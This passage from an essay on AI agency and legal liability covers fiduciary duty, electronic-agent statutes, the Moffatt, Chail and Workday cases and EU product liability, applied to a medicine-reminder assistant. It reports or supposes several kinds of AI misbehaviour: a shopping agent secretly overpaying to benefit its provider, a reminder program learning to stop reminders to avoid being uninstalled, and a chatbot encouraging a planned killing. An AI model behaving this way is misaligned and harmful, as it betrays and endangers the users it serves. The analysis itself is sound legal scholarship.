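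Floridi and Sanders count the assistant as a moral agent, and Johnson, for reasons to do with intention, does not. But they needn't disagree about whether the company has to answer for it. Floridi and Sanders separate being the source of a harm from being responsible for it, so calling the assistant an agent in their sense takes no responsibility away from anyone.

### The legal meaning of "agent"

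Lawyers used "agent" in a precise sense long before software existed. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) takes its definition from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law. Two people agree that one of them, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under her control. Their relationship is fiduciary, which means the agent must act for the principal's benefit and not his own.

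An agent has the authority the principal gives him and whatever he can reasonably assume it includes. If a woman asks an agent to send a document overnight for up to 100 dollars and doesn't name a courier, he may choose one. If he spends 150 dollars, he has gone beyond his authority and may have to pay the extra 50 himself. He also owes her loyalty, so if she gives him 10,000 dollars to buy a hundred items and he gets them for 9,000, he can't keep the difference.

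An AI assistant raises similar problems, because its user can't list everything it may and may not do. But it doesn't meet the definition. It never agreed to act for her, at least in any sense the law recognises. It has no money to repay the 50 dollars, and the threat of having to pay gives it no reason to be careful. Riedl and Desai therefore warn against treating software as equivalent to a human agent, though they think developers can learn from human agents' duties.

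Loyalty is the most useful of these for memory aids. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds an item at 425 dollars but buys it for 450, because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. The user may never find out. A reminder program could be disloyal in the same way without anyone intending to hurt the patient. If the provider earns more when users keep the program installed, and users remove programs that bother them, the provider benefits if the program learns to send fewer reminders. A human carer who stopped reminding her patient to take tablets because she wanted to be liked would be failing in her duty.

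In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) finds the word "agent" more fitting because a user delegates tasks to an AI system that acts on her behalf. He calls such a system an actor rather than a mere tool. Yet he agrees that the law treats it as software or property, and that it lacks the legal personhood and guilty mind required for criminal responsibility. He also notes that the developer's instructions limit what the system will do for its user. When a client hires a lawyer, no one is in quite the developer's position.

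Krook discusses *R v Chail* (2023), in which a man told an AI companion about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II and it encouraged him. The judge found that this was part of the reason he went ahead, but reached no conclusion about the chatbot's own guilt, and the court sentenced only the man. Krook says that a person who had encouraged him in this way would probably have been guilty too. However, Krook finds it impractical to hold AI agents themselves responsible for crimes and would extend the liability of users and developers instead.

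### What legislators and courts have decided

American contract law recognises "electronic agents". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, defines one as a program that can start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if nobody knew at the time what the programs were doing. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 also accepts contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the law attributes the agents' actions to the person who would be bound.

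Electronic agents are not agents in the *Restatement*'s sense. The official comment on the 1999 Act describes an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, and states the general rule that whoever employs a tool is responsible for its results. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and not just automatically, and left it to the courts to interpret the definition accordingly. In this part of the law, something can be called an agent so that its user can't disown what it does. If the patient's assistant orders a month's tablets from an online pharmacy while she is asleep, she probably still has to pay for them.

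The Act gives her some protection when she deals with someone else's program. Suppose she orders ten boxes from the pharmacy's program when she meant to order one. She can cancel the order if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. She must also tell the pharmacy promptly, return the boxes or follow its reasonable instructions, and not have benefited from the boxes.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal considered an airline's attempt to deny responsibility for its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a passenger could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, didn't allow this. Riedl and Desai cite the incident as an example of what they call the errant tool problem.

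Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot, and that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, but few of them seem likely to accept the airline's argument, since even a human employee's mistake would usually have been the airline's responsibility.

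*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, is about an agent in the legal sense, someone who acts on another's behalf. Derek Mobley said that he had applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not his prospective employer. In July 2024 the judge allowed the claim to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it part of the traditional work of hiring, including rejecting people. She did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

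The word "agent" affected responsibility here, but the alleged agent was the company that supplied the software, not the software itself. The theory adds a possible defendant without excusing the employers. Similarly, if a hospital hired an outside company to remind its patients, responsibility might depend on whether that company had taken over part of the hospital's work or had only sold it a tool. The analogy is loose because the ruling interpreted employment discrimination law, not medical injury law.

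California's AB 316, which took effect at the start of 2026, also bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that the harm wasn't foreseeable, or that someone else was also at fault. So the law rules out the simplest appeal to a responsibility gap but still allows much of Matthias's reasoning. The maker of the patient's assistant couldn't use the defence that the assistant decided by itself to stop, but it could argue that no reasonable company would have expected this. That argument would be weak, because the program was built to learn from dismissals.

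The European Union's new product liability directive relies less on foresight. It covers products, including software and AI systems, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider, among other things, the effect of any ability to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer can often escape liability for a defect that arose after it sold the product, but not if the cause was an update or something else still under its control.

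Under these rules, the notebook would almost certainly not be defective, since people don't expect a notebook to prevent them from misreading a tick. An alarm with a faulty speaker, or one that an update had silenced, probably would be. The patient would also have a good argument that the assistant was defective, because people are entitled to expect that a medicine reminder won't stop working without warning. If her own carelessness had contributed to the accident, a court could reduce the compensation the manufacturer owed her.

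She would have difficulty proving her case. The assistant may have kept learning since that Thursday, and the provider may have the only record of what it had learned by then. The directive allows a court to order the company to disclose evidence. If technical questions still make the case excessively difficult to prove, and she shows that there was likely a defect, or that it likely caused the injury, the court can presume so. The company can then try to rebut that presumption.
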